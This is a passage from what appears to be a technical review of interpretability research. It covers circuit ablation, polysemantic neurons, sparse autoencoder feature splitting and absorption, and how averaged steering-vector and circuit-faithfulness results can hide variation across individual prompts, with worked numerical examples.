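| Different parts for P and Q | 40 points | 5 points | 5 points | 40 points |

Removing one part at a time can miss a mechanism that has a backup. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, removing any one of the three core connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Researchers should therefore also remove parts together.

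The crossed pattern in the last row rules out errors in the scores, but it does not prove there are two mechanisms. If X held the name "Mary" and Y held "John", removing each would also harm only its own prompts. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to copy activations between the two types of prompt, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, using prompts for which the proposed mechanisms predict different answers. If the model uses one procedure with different content, copying the signal for "John" into a "Mary" prompt should produce "John". If the procedures differ, the copied activation should have no effect or lead to another answer that the second procedure predicts.

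The two name orders in IOI show why the second step matters. ABBA and BABA prompts may share one mechanism, at least in its final steps, although the different signals that ACC++ found for them seem to suggest two. Wang and colleagues got wrong answers when they swapped the position signal, as one would expect if the same later heads read a signal that takes a different value in each order. Even if the mechanism is shared, researchers may still need to separate the two orders before averaging.

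## Whether one description fits a unit with several roles

Researchers usually finish an analysis by giving each part of the model a short description, such as "copies the name" or "responds to Texas". Like an average, a description summarises what the part does on many inputs, so it misleads if the part does something unrelated on some of them. This problem affects neurons, attention heads and even the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that researchers introduced to avoid it.

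### Superposition

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which is *superposition*. Language models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so several concepts have to share each neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It can give the concepts three directions, 120° apart:

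A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can test for a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the tests correctly give 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give only 0.5.

Sharing neurons is worthwhile when concepts are rare. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, two or more coincide on only about 0.03%. With one concept per neuron, the layer would avoid the errors these overlaps cause, but it would miss the third concept whenever it occurred, on 1% of tokens. However, sharing makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron has the value −0.5 for both B and C, so this value alone doesn't show which is present.

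### What the strongest activations leave out

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one concept, which occurs on 0.1% of tokens, 3 on another, which occurs on 2%, and zero everywhere else. Its mean activation is 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07, and you can't tell from that number that the neuron responds to two concepts.

Researchers more often describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly. The rarer concept activates this neuron more strongly and occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens, so the 20 strongest examples will all contain it. A label based on them will omit the more common concept, which accounts for 95% of the tokens that activate the neuron and 86% of its total activation.

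Real neurons show a similar imbalance. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations of neurons in vision models account for only a very small part of their causal effect. The inputs behind weaker activations were often very different from those behind the strongest ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of an SAE feature that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, such as "atomic bombs", but also activates weakly on news about troops and other attacks.

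*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes assigning each concept a range of a neuron's activations instead of the whole neuron. The range depends on the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on examples of the concept. For the neuron above, the method's ranges would separate values near 10 from values near 3. The method could not separate B from C in the superposition example, because both give the first neuron the same value.

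### The BERT illusion

A label can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used any one of these datasets alone would have found a convincing label.

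Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But both found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. Across the four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's activations. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions, and within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. So the highest-scoring sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a particular role, and 2.5 themes are likewise weak evidence that it has several. They recommend testing every label on more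 than one dataset. Doing so can expose a false label, but showing that a role is real also requires an intervention.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents PRISM, a method that gives each neuron several descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster. OpenAI had earlier labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions of that neuron include quantities, personal experiences, and indefinite articles such as "a".

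The paper scores a description by how well the neuron's activation separates texts written to fit it from control texts. In GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives one description. This comparison favours PRISM because it had five chances, and its average description scored only 0.65. The best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons also scored 0.65, and the gap between that score and 0.85 is better evidence that the extra descriptions capture something real. PRISM ignores the lower 99% of activations, so it can miss roles that appear only there.

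### Attention heads with several roles

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for multiple roles in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the joined outputs of its 12 heads. Each feature's direction has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For every head, they read examples of the ten features to which that head contributed the largest share.

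All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. This figure depends on their judgement of which features are related, and a feature's examples can be misleading, as the BERT results show. They therefore checked one head without SAEs.

The features for head 2 in layer 10 suggested two unrelated roles, copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing web addresses. Kissane and colleagues wrote a separate dataset for each task and ablated the heads in that layer one at a time. On both tasks, removing head 2 increased the model's prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer. An average over the two datasets would show that the head matters, but not that it has two roles.

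In indirect object identification, researchers had closely studied a "position" signal that carries information to later heads about where the repeated name first appeared. Kissane and colleagues also found that "position" was too broad a description, because the relevant features depended on whether that name had come before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had new names and extra text but the same order around "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When the replacement prompts differed from the originals only in having "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained.

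Heads in larger models can be even more mixed. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into operations, such as copying or reading distant content words. It leaves out attention to "sink" tokens, where a head puts its weight when it has nothing to contribute. For the median head, a description based on the most common operation would cover less than a quarter of the remaining attention. That share depends on how finely the paper divides the operations. Several heads may also carry out a single function together, as *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* notes.

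A head's role can change even when the facts in the prompt stay the same. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts with three numbered facts. Each prompt asked about either fact 1 or fact 2, and the model had to say whether that fact described a connection as present. They computed a difference-in-means vector between the two instructions and added it to the activations while the written instruction still asked about fact 1. Both models answered about fact 2 instead. In Gemma, fact 2's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and by 97 points in a later head.

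Mohapatra and Bassett then tested whether an average over the two tasks could describe how the earlier head affects the later one. For each prompt, they estimated this relationship with and without the added vector. Using the estimate for the current task instead of the average of the two reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma, but by only 5.0% in Qwen. A more abstract description, such as "responds to whichever fact the model is checking", might still cover both tasks. It would be accurate, but predicting the head's output would also require knowing the current task.

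### Grouping a feature's examples by their causes

PRISM separates examples by meaning, but texts on one topic may activate a feature for different reasons. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, group the examples by what caused the activation. Their method, CircuitLens, uses transcoder features and has five steps:

1. Sample 100 texts from the whole range of the feature's activations, giving extra weight to the rare strong ones.
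2. For each text, list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation.
3. Compute the overlap between each pair of lists, with the same measure that Rai and colleagues used for circuits.
4. Group similar texts with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that needs no preset number of clusters and can leave texts unassigned.
5. Keep only the words that contributed to the activation, have a language model describe each cluster, and merge the descriptions into one.

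In one cluster, a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B is active on common words such as "and", "our" and "in" when they occur in anatomical text. The earlier features that contribute to its activation concern joints and body parts, and the model goes on to write a body part, such as "knee" after "flexion in". Another of the feature's clusters depends on earlier features for dashes and hyphenated expressions, and a third involves medical text with abbreviations or the symbol "@". These patterns would be hard to find from the active words alone.

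Another feature in the same layer is active on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". A description that covered only the words it is active on would leave out this effect.

However, different clusters do not always represent different roles. In layer 12, the examples for one feature fell into several clusters, but all of them involved something already mentioned or marked by a word such as "this" or "former". A feature for colour words split into white clothes and green or black containers, with a grey mouse and white flowers left unassigned. A looser setting grouped all these examples together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider this the clearer interpretation because the examples share earlier features for colours and materials. The average number of clusters per feature, which ranged from 1.05 in layer 0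 to 4.5 in layer 7, is therefore not the average number of roles.

To score descriptions, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used three main measures. Clarity is high if texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature strongly. Responsiveness is high if natural texts that fit the description activate it more than random ones do. Purity is high if the feature is active mainly on texts that fit. The baseline, MaxAct*, describes a feature from its strongest activations without looking at their causes. Averaged over the ten layers they tested, the scores are:

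| Method | Texts sampled from | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | whole range, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens | strongest activations, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | strongest activations, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

With the same data, tracing causes made the descriptions much clearer but hardly changed their purity. Purity is the more relevant measure for polysemantic features, because a description that omits a common role should score badly on it. A description of only one role can still score well on clarity, because the test texts come from the description itself. Sampling the whole range gave lower purity than MaxAct*, but it also used about a hundredth as much data, so the table doesn't show whether the wider range helps or hurts. The final merged description also doesn't show how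 common each role is.

### How far sparse autoencoders solve the problem

Researchers developed SAEs to undo superposition. An SAE has many more features than the layer has dimensions, so each concept can in principle have its own feature. This works fairly well for many features. Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of a random sample of features from GPT-2 small to be interpretable.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model a feature's description and three texts, with low, medium and high activations, and asking it to rank the texts by activation. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. This method is stricter than testing on random tokens. A feature might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles but be active on only one token in 10,000. A test on 100 random tokens would then have a 99% chance of containing no active example, so a predictor given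 the label "Socrates" could get a perfect score by saying that the feature is never active.

They also separated features by *dominance*, the average share of an SAE's total activation that a feature accounts for. Rankings based on the descriptions were right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, so they failed in more than a third of cases in both groups. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. But a score that counts all features equally gives little weight to the features that account for most of the activation.

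SAEs can also divide one concept among several features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. If the model uses the general category, each feature describes only a fragment of it. Splitting gets worse as SAEs get larger, according to *Tree SAE* (2026).

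*Feature absorption* leaves gaps in a feature instead. *Tree SAE* describes a feature for female names that is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature has taken over. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why training encourages this. Let w₁ be the direction for female names and w₂ the direction for what is specific to "Lily". The activation is w₁ for other female names and w₁ + w₂ for "Lily". An SAE can reconstruct both exactly in two ways:

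| | Active features for "Mary" | Active features for "Lily" |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | w₁ | w₁ and w₂ |
| With absorption | w₁ | one feature with direction w₁ + w₂ |

Suppose other female names make up 9% of tokens and "Lily" 1%, and the training penalty is 1 for each active feature. The average penalty is 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11 without absorption and 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 with it. Training therefore favours absorption, although it stops the general feature from activating on "Lily". A researcher who averaged that feature over sentences about Lily would get zero and might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented a female name.

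Researchers can measure absorption by comparing features with a probe. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a test on the first letters of words. The test identifies words where the main "starts with S" feature fails, the probe still gives the right answer, and another feature supplies the probe's direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews results in which average absorption rates reach about 0.35, rising as SAEs get larger and use fewer features at a time.

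Better training may not remove all of these problems. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in a simplified setting that restricting every feature to one concept makes an SAE reconstruct activations less accurately and use its features less sparingly. How polysemantic the best SAE is depends on the data, especially on how often concepts occur together. The proof may not carry over to real language models, but it suggests that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee features with a single meaning.

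### What a description has to report

A description is safer to use if it gives the range of activations researchers checked. If a monitoring system raised an alarm whenever the "nuclear weapons" feature was active, it would also flag ordinary news about troops. A threshold at the bottom of the checked range would prevent many of these false alarms, but it could miss mentions of nuclear weapons that activate the feature only weakly.

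The description also has to name the datasets it was based on, since a label that fits Quora questions may not fit novels. If a feature was labelled using general web text, the label needs another check before anyone relies on it for medical records or computer code. Even several datasets can lack examples of rare concepts.

Finally, users need to know what share of cases the description leaves unexplained, and how researchers counted them. For the neuron with activations of 10 and 3, a label for the rarer concept leaves 95% of active tokens and 86% of total activation unexplained. The unexplained share of the neuron's effect on the output could differ from both, and measuring it requires ablation.

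These shares leave out cases where a feature should be active but isn't, so absorption needs a separate test. Kissane and colleagues ran one in a two-layer model, on a feature that predicts "board" when the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text. They wrote a simple rule for that pattern and compared it with the feature on a million tokens. Strong activations nearly always fitted the rule, while some weak ones did not. In 68 cases the pattern was present but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and found that "board" would have been the wrong prediction, often because a stronger repeated pattern in the text pointed to another word.

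## Whether an average effect holds for individual inputs

Kissane and colleagues could read every case in which their feature failed to activate, because there were only 68. Researchers who test an intervention on thousands of prompts usually report its mean effect instead. That mean can be accurate even if few prompts show an effect close to it. Researchers have now measured how much individual prompts differ from the mean for both steering vectors and circuits.

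### A true average from part of the data

A 2024 forum note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes the problem in general terms. A researcher hypothesizes that an intervention on a model, such as ablating one component, raises a metric such as the logit difference. The researcher computes the mean of the metric over a dataset with and without the intervention, and accepts the hypothesis if the intervention raises the mean. But the mean can rise even when the dataset includes prompts on which the hypothesis is false, so the researcher would accept the hypothesis for those prompts too. For example, if the intervention adds 2 to the metric on some prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, the mean rises whenever the first group makes up more than a third of the dataset.

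A significance test on the mean doesn't show whether an effect holds for individual inputs. Suppose an ablation changes the logit difference by 2 on half of 1,000 prompts and has no effect on the other half. The mean change is 1, the standard deviation is 1, and the standard error of the mean is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. The mean is therefore more than 30 standard errors from zero, even though the ablation does nothing on half the prompts. Testing more prompts would reduce the standard error, but the effect would still vary just as much from prompt to prompt.

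The note's author had met this problem twice, first with a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for indirect object identification (IOI). Causal tests on the whole dataset supported this, but the feature's activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts, where the answer is the second name. The average correctly showed that the feature matters for the dataset, but it would be a mistake to include the feature in an account of how the model handles ABBA prompts. When asked whether the circuit containing the feature was spurious, the author guessed that it was not, but had not tested this rigorously.

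The author recommends reporting the variance with the mean and checking how much of it a suspected factor explains. Suppose the average effect is 2 on BABA prompts and 0 on ABBA prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each name order. If the two orders are equally common, the variance between them is 1 and the variance within them is 0.25, so name order explains 1/1.25, or 80%, of the total. This works only for a factor the researcher had reason to suspect in advance. Someone who tries enough factors will find one that fits by chance, and deleting prompts until the variance is small has the same fault.

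### Steerability on single examples

The note's second case was a steering vector for support of gun rights. The average response rose smoothly as the vector got stronger, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) published the first detailed study of this variation, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, building difference-in-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a personality, an opinion or a behaviour relevant to AI safety. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

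For each question, they measured the model's *propensity* m, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the *steerability*. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope is

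s = (1/7) Σ λ · m(λ)

The formula is linear in m, so the slope of a dataset's mean propensity is the mean of the slopes for its examples. If half of the examples have a slope of 2 and the other half have a slope of −1, the dataset has a slope of 0.5, and its mean propensity rises steadily.

Tan and colleagues call an example with a negative slope *anti-steerable*. Every behaviour they tested had some anti-steerable examples, and in several datasets they made up almost half. In the datasets where steering worked best, the slopes tended to form one cluster around the median, while in those where it worked worst, they more often formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. When there are two clusters, the mean can fall between them, where there are few examples.

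The choice of layer does not seem to explain the poor results. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and found the same layer as before in almost all of them.

On an anti-steerable example, steering lowers the propensity but may not change the model's answer. If the propensity falls from 5 to 4, the model still prefers the answer that shows the behaviour. The mean propensity can also rise while the model shows the behaviour less often. Suppose steering raises the propensity from 3 to 9 on one question and lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5 on another. The mean change is +2.5, but the model now prefers the answer that shows the behaviour on one question instead of two.

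### Biases towards a letter or a word

Some of the variation comes from how the answers were labelled and worded. In many datasets, the vector worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had one letter than when it had the other. The favoured letter was B in a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal, and A in one about self-awareness. Some answers were also just "Yes" or "No", and steering towards "Yes" generally worked better. Tan and colleagues call this a *steerability bias* because it affects how much the model's preference changes, whereas an ordinary letter bias affects which answer the model prefers to begin with.

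A small bias of this kind can produce many anti-steerable examples. Suppose a vector raises the preference for the behaviour by 0.5 and also raises the preference for B over A by 1. The total effect is then +1.5 when B is the desired answer and −0.5 when A is. If A and B are the desired answer equally often, the mean effect is +0.5 and half of the examples are anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues had already randomised the letters when they built the vectors. This should remove the average difference between A and B from the vectors, but later layers may still respond to the vectors differently in the two cases. The biases explained much of the variance in some datasets but little in others, so most of the variance in many datasets still has no known cause.

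### Why some behaviours steer more reliably

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that would predict reliability. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. The training prompts included one or more of three elements, which were a filled-in answer, an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven prompt types, since positive and negative prompts with none of these elements would be identical.

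All seven prompt types raised the mean propensity, and none was clearly best. But with each type, steering at a strength of 1 lowered the propensity on a substantial minority of examples. The overall share was about a third, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, also compared the vectors' effects. The effects of different prompt types were strongly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual examples were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors for the same behaviour can therefore have similar average effects but work on different examples.

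The first predictor of reliability was directional agreement. For each training question i, dᵢ is the positive activation minus the negative one. The steering vector v is the mean of these differences, and directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between dᵢ and v. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable examples. One vector is a fair substitute for all the differences when they point in similar directions, but otherwise they partly cancel and v is much shorter than a typical difference.

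The amount of cancellation gives a rough estimate of the agreement. The average of dᵢ · v is v · v, because v is the mean of the dᵢ. If all the differences have the same length L, then

average cosine = (v · v) / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖ / L

In the most steerable datasets, Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which suggests an average cosine of about 0.5 between the two. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, which suggests an average cosine below 0.25. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, so even in the most steerable datasets the average direction only loosely approximates the direction for a typical example.

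Braun also checked whether variation in the lengths could explain why steering fails, since a single steering strength would suit few examples if some needed a small push and others a very large one. In every dataset, the distribution of lengths had one roughly symmetric peak, and the spread relative to the mean was similar in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun concludes that steering fails mainly because the directions differ between examples.

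Even if the lengths of the differences form a single peak, the examples could still fall into separate groups, since differences that point in opposite directions can have the same length. Differences scattered in many directions could also have similar lengths. Researchers would have to look for clusters in the directions to tell these cases apart.

The second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index,

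d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √[½(σ⁺² + σ⁻²)]

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean positions of the two groups along the vector and σ⁺ and σ⁻ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and the overlap is large. In the less steerable datasets, the groups overlapped along the steering vector, but Braun found that other linear directions could separate them with little or no overlap. The model's activations still distinguished the two answers, but the difference in means was a poor direction for seeing it.

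Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the unreliable vectors. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 question pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500, so the mean was stable even where the examples were inconsistent with each other.

The evidence for both predictors is correlational, as Braun acknowledges. One result counts against the idea that raising directional agreement would make steering more reliable. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. Perhaps the instruction's shared wording made the differences more alike without making them represent the behaviour better. These vectors may also have been at a disadvantage because the test questions had no instructions.

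### Conflicting evidence on separation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no link between how far apart positive and negative activations were and how well steering worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, deception, punctuation styles, pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed each target. The correlation between these scores and the size of the difference between the activations was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

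This doesn't directly contradict the result for d′, because Bas and Novak did not divide the difference by the spread. Two groups that are 6 apart with standard deviations of 6 have a larger raw difference than two groups that are 2 apart with standard deviations of 0.5, but a smaller d′ (1 versus 4). Bas and Novak also measured the average score after steering, not the share of examples that moved the wrong way.

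The choice of measure may not explain the whole conflict, however. In Braun's data, the more steerable datasets also tended to have larger raw differences, so the size of the raw difference should have had some predictive value. The mix of targets may matter too. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on average for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures, while prompting the same model scored 87.9 and 89.1. Such a large gap in steering scores between types of target could hide a relationship within each type.

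Billa (2026) had a similar problem with mixed tasks in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Billa tried to predict how well steering would work using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from an earlier layer. The predictor was the logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer, measured by how often the correct answer ranked first. If the activations already favour the right output tokens, adding a difference in means should raise the target's probability. Across five tasks as different as arithmetic and geography, this accuracy did not significantly predict how well steering worked (ρ = 0.18). But across 24 families of prompts with matched formats and two possible answers each, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Steering worked well for continents, for example, but hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even.

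These correlations use the average change in a target word's probability, so they show which concepts respond to steering but not which prompts do.

### Can anyone predict the effect on one example?

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the effect of steering on a single example is hard to predict even when the steering vector is good. For each example, they define an ideal direction from the current output state to one that expresses the target concept. A vector averaged over many examples will deviate from this direction. The part of the vector perpendicular to the ideal direction can help or hinder steering, depending on how the target concept overlaps with other concepts in that example.

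A simplified case shows why cosine similarity cannot determine whether a steering vector works on an individual input. If the ideal direction for an input is (1, 0), the steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. But if adding a vector (x, y) changes the target's logit by x + 3y, the first vector raises the logit by 2.5 and the second lowers it by 0.5. On another input, where the change is x − 3y, the results are reversed.

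Gao and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the difference between an example's two states shows how large the sideways part is, but not whether that part will help. They therefore expect overall trends in steerability to be visible even though individual outcomes are unpredictable. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites one of their tests, in which the similarity of difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the steering outcome, and concludes that an aggregate is the stable quantity to measure.

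That conclusion fits the evidence on similarity, but other information may still help predict the effect. In Tan and colleagues' data, the letter of the desired answer predicted part of it, and we can know the letter without knowing the ideal direction.

A steering vector made for one prompt may work less well on that prompt than an average of vectors made for many prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used 30 prompts from a German-language test of Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, the researchers had already optimised a string of text that produced the target behaviour when appended. They used the change in activations caused by each string as a steering vector. At double strength, steering each prompt with its own vector succeeded on 19 of the 30 prompts, while steering with the mean of all 30 vectors succeeded on 24. At normal strength, the figures were 15 and 20.

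This is good evidence that averaging removed noise from the individual vectors. But the totals don't show whether the mean vector worked on every prompt where the prompt's own vector had worked. It may have succeeded on more than five new prompts and failed on some of the others.

### Differences between models

An average effect in one model may also be a poor guide to the effect in another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, the *function vector*, relies on averages, although none of the three is difference-in-means steering. It averages the output of each selected attention head over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. It then adds the sum of these averages to the activations on a prompt without demonstrations. A *task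 vector* instead replaces an activation with one from a prompt that contains demonstrations.

Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy of these methods with the accuracy of the same model when the prompt contained five demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task that reached each share of that accuracy:

| Method | 50% of the accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
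|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. Even so, function vectors with their default settings failed to reach half of the accuracy in most cases. The third method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at different layers to make its answers more factual. It helped the first Llama models, which were used in the original tests, but most other models improved little or got worse.

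Difference-in-means steering may transfer better between models. Tan and colleagues found that datasets on which steering worked well in Llama tended to be ones on which it worked well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But they compared only a few models, and a similar ranking of datasets doesn't mean that the same examples respond to steering in each model.

### Circuit scores on single prompts

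A circuit can also match a model on average but not on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit had higher faithfulness scores on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Even with name order, ablation method and formula fixed, the scores varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that, by this measure, the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

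The choice of ablation also changed the scores. Wang and colleagues had replaced the whole output of each head outside the circuit, so every later component received the replacement. Miller and colleagues instead replaced only the connections outside the circuit, and the scores rose substantially. When they also kept track of token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the right name had a larger advantage in the circuit than in the full model. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with a mean, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole outputs. Ignoring the token positions specified by the circuit also lowered the scores.

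Each ablation removes different information, so these differences are not just measurement error. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential if the activation is set to zero, because that removes the positions. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

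The order of averaging, which also changes the score, matters most when the full model has almost no preference on some prompts. Consider these two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000% |
| Mean | 2.505 | 2.5 | 5,040% |

Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.5 / 2.505, or 99.8%, instead of 5,040%. The score is nearly perfect because the circuit's errors on the two prompts, each about 1 in size, have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

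The two methods differ only in how they weight the prompts. If the model's logit difference on prompt i is Mᵢ and the circuit's is Cᵢ, then

Σ Cᵢ / Σ Mᵢ = Σ (Mᵢ / Σ Mⱼ) · (Cᵢ / Mᵢ)

Averaging first therefore weights each prompt's percentage by the model's own logit difference. In the example, prompt 1 gets 99.8% of the weight. Taking the percentages first gives both prompts equal weight, so a prompt with a tiny denominator can dominate the result. The mean absolute error avoids both problems. Here it is 0.995, so the circuit is off by about one logit on average.

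The example also suggests that scores in the tens of thousands of percent are weak evidence of a bad circuit, since they may come from prompts where the model has almost no preference. The spread of the middle half of the scores is better evidence, because a few extreme prompts barely affect it. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers report both average and worst-case performance, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso later did.

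### When a tool only has to work on average

Defenders of these tools can reply that an intervention doesn't have to work on every input to be useful. Tan and colleagues themselves use averages to measure broad changes in behaviour across a dataset. Suppose a developer wants a model to flatter users less, and steering cuts the share of flattering answers from 20% to 12%. Among 100 answers, steering may have removed flattery from eight and added it to none, or removed it from 14 and added it to six. If every flattering answer does the same harm, these two outcomes are equally good and the developer needs only the average.

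An average is also enough to choose between two layers or steering strengths for the same set of inputs, if it measures what the developer cares about. A reliable non-zero mean effect shows that a component matters for at least some prompts, though a component can still matter for some prompts when its mean effect is zero.

The reply doesn't work for claims about a single input, such as whether steering will help a particular user. A mean effect also can't justify including a component in the mechanism for every prompt, as the BABA feature shows. If the newly spoiled answers do more harm than the fixed ones did before, the developer in the example needs to know how many were spoiled.

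The mean can also change when the mix of inputs changes. The intervention with an effect of +2 on one kind of prompt and −1 on another has a mean effect of +0.5 if the two kinds are equally common, but −0.4 if the first kind makes up only 20% of prompts after release. To recalculate the mean for the new mix, a developer needs to know the effect on each kind of prompt, not just the overall mean.

Average steerability did often hold when Tan and colleagues changed the prompt. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged a behaviour, and steerability before and after had a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering carried over somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a practical problem because developers often want steering vectors for behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

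## Whether averaging loses rare signals that matter for safety

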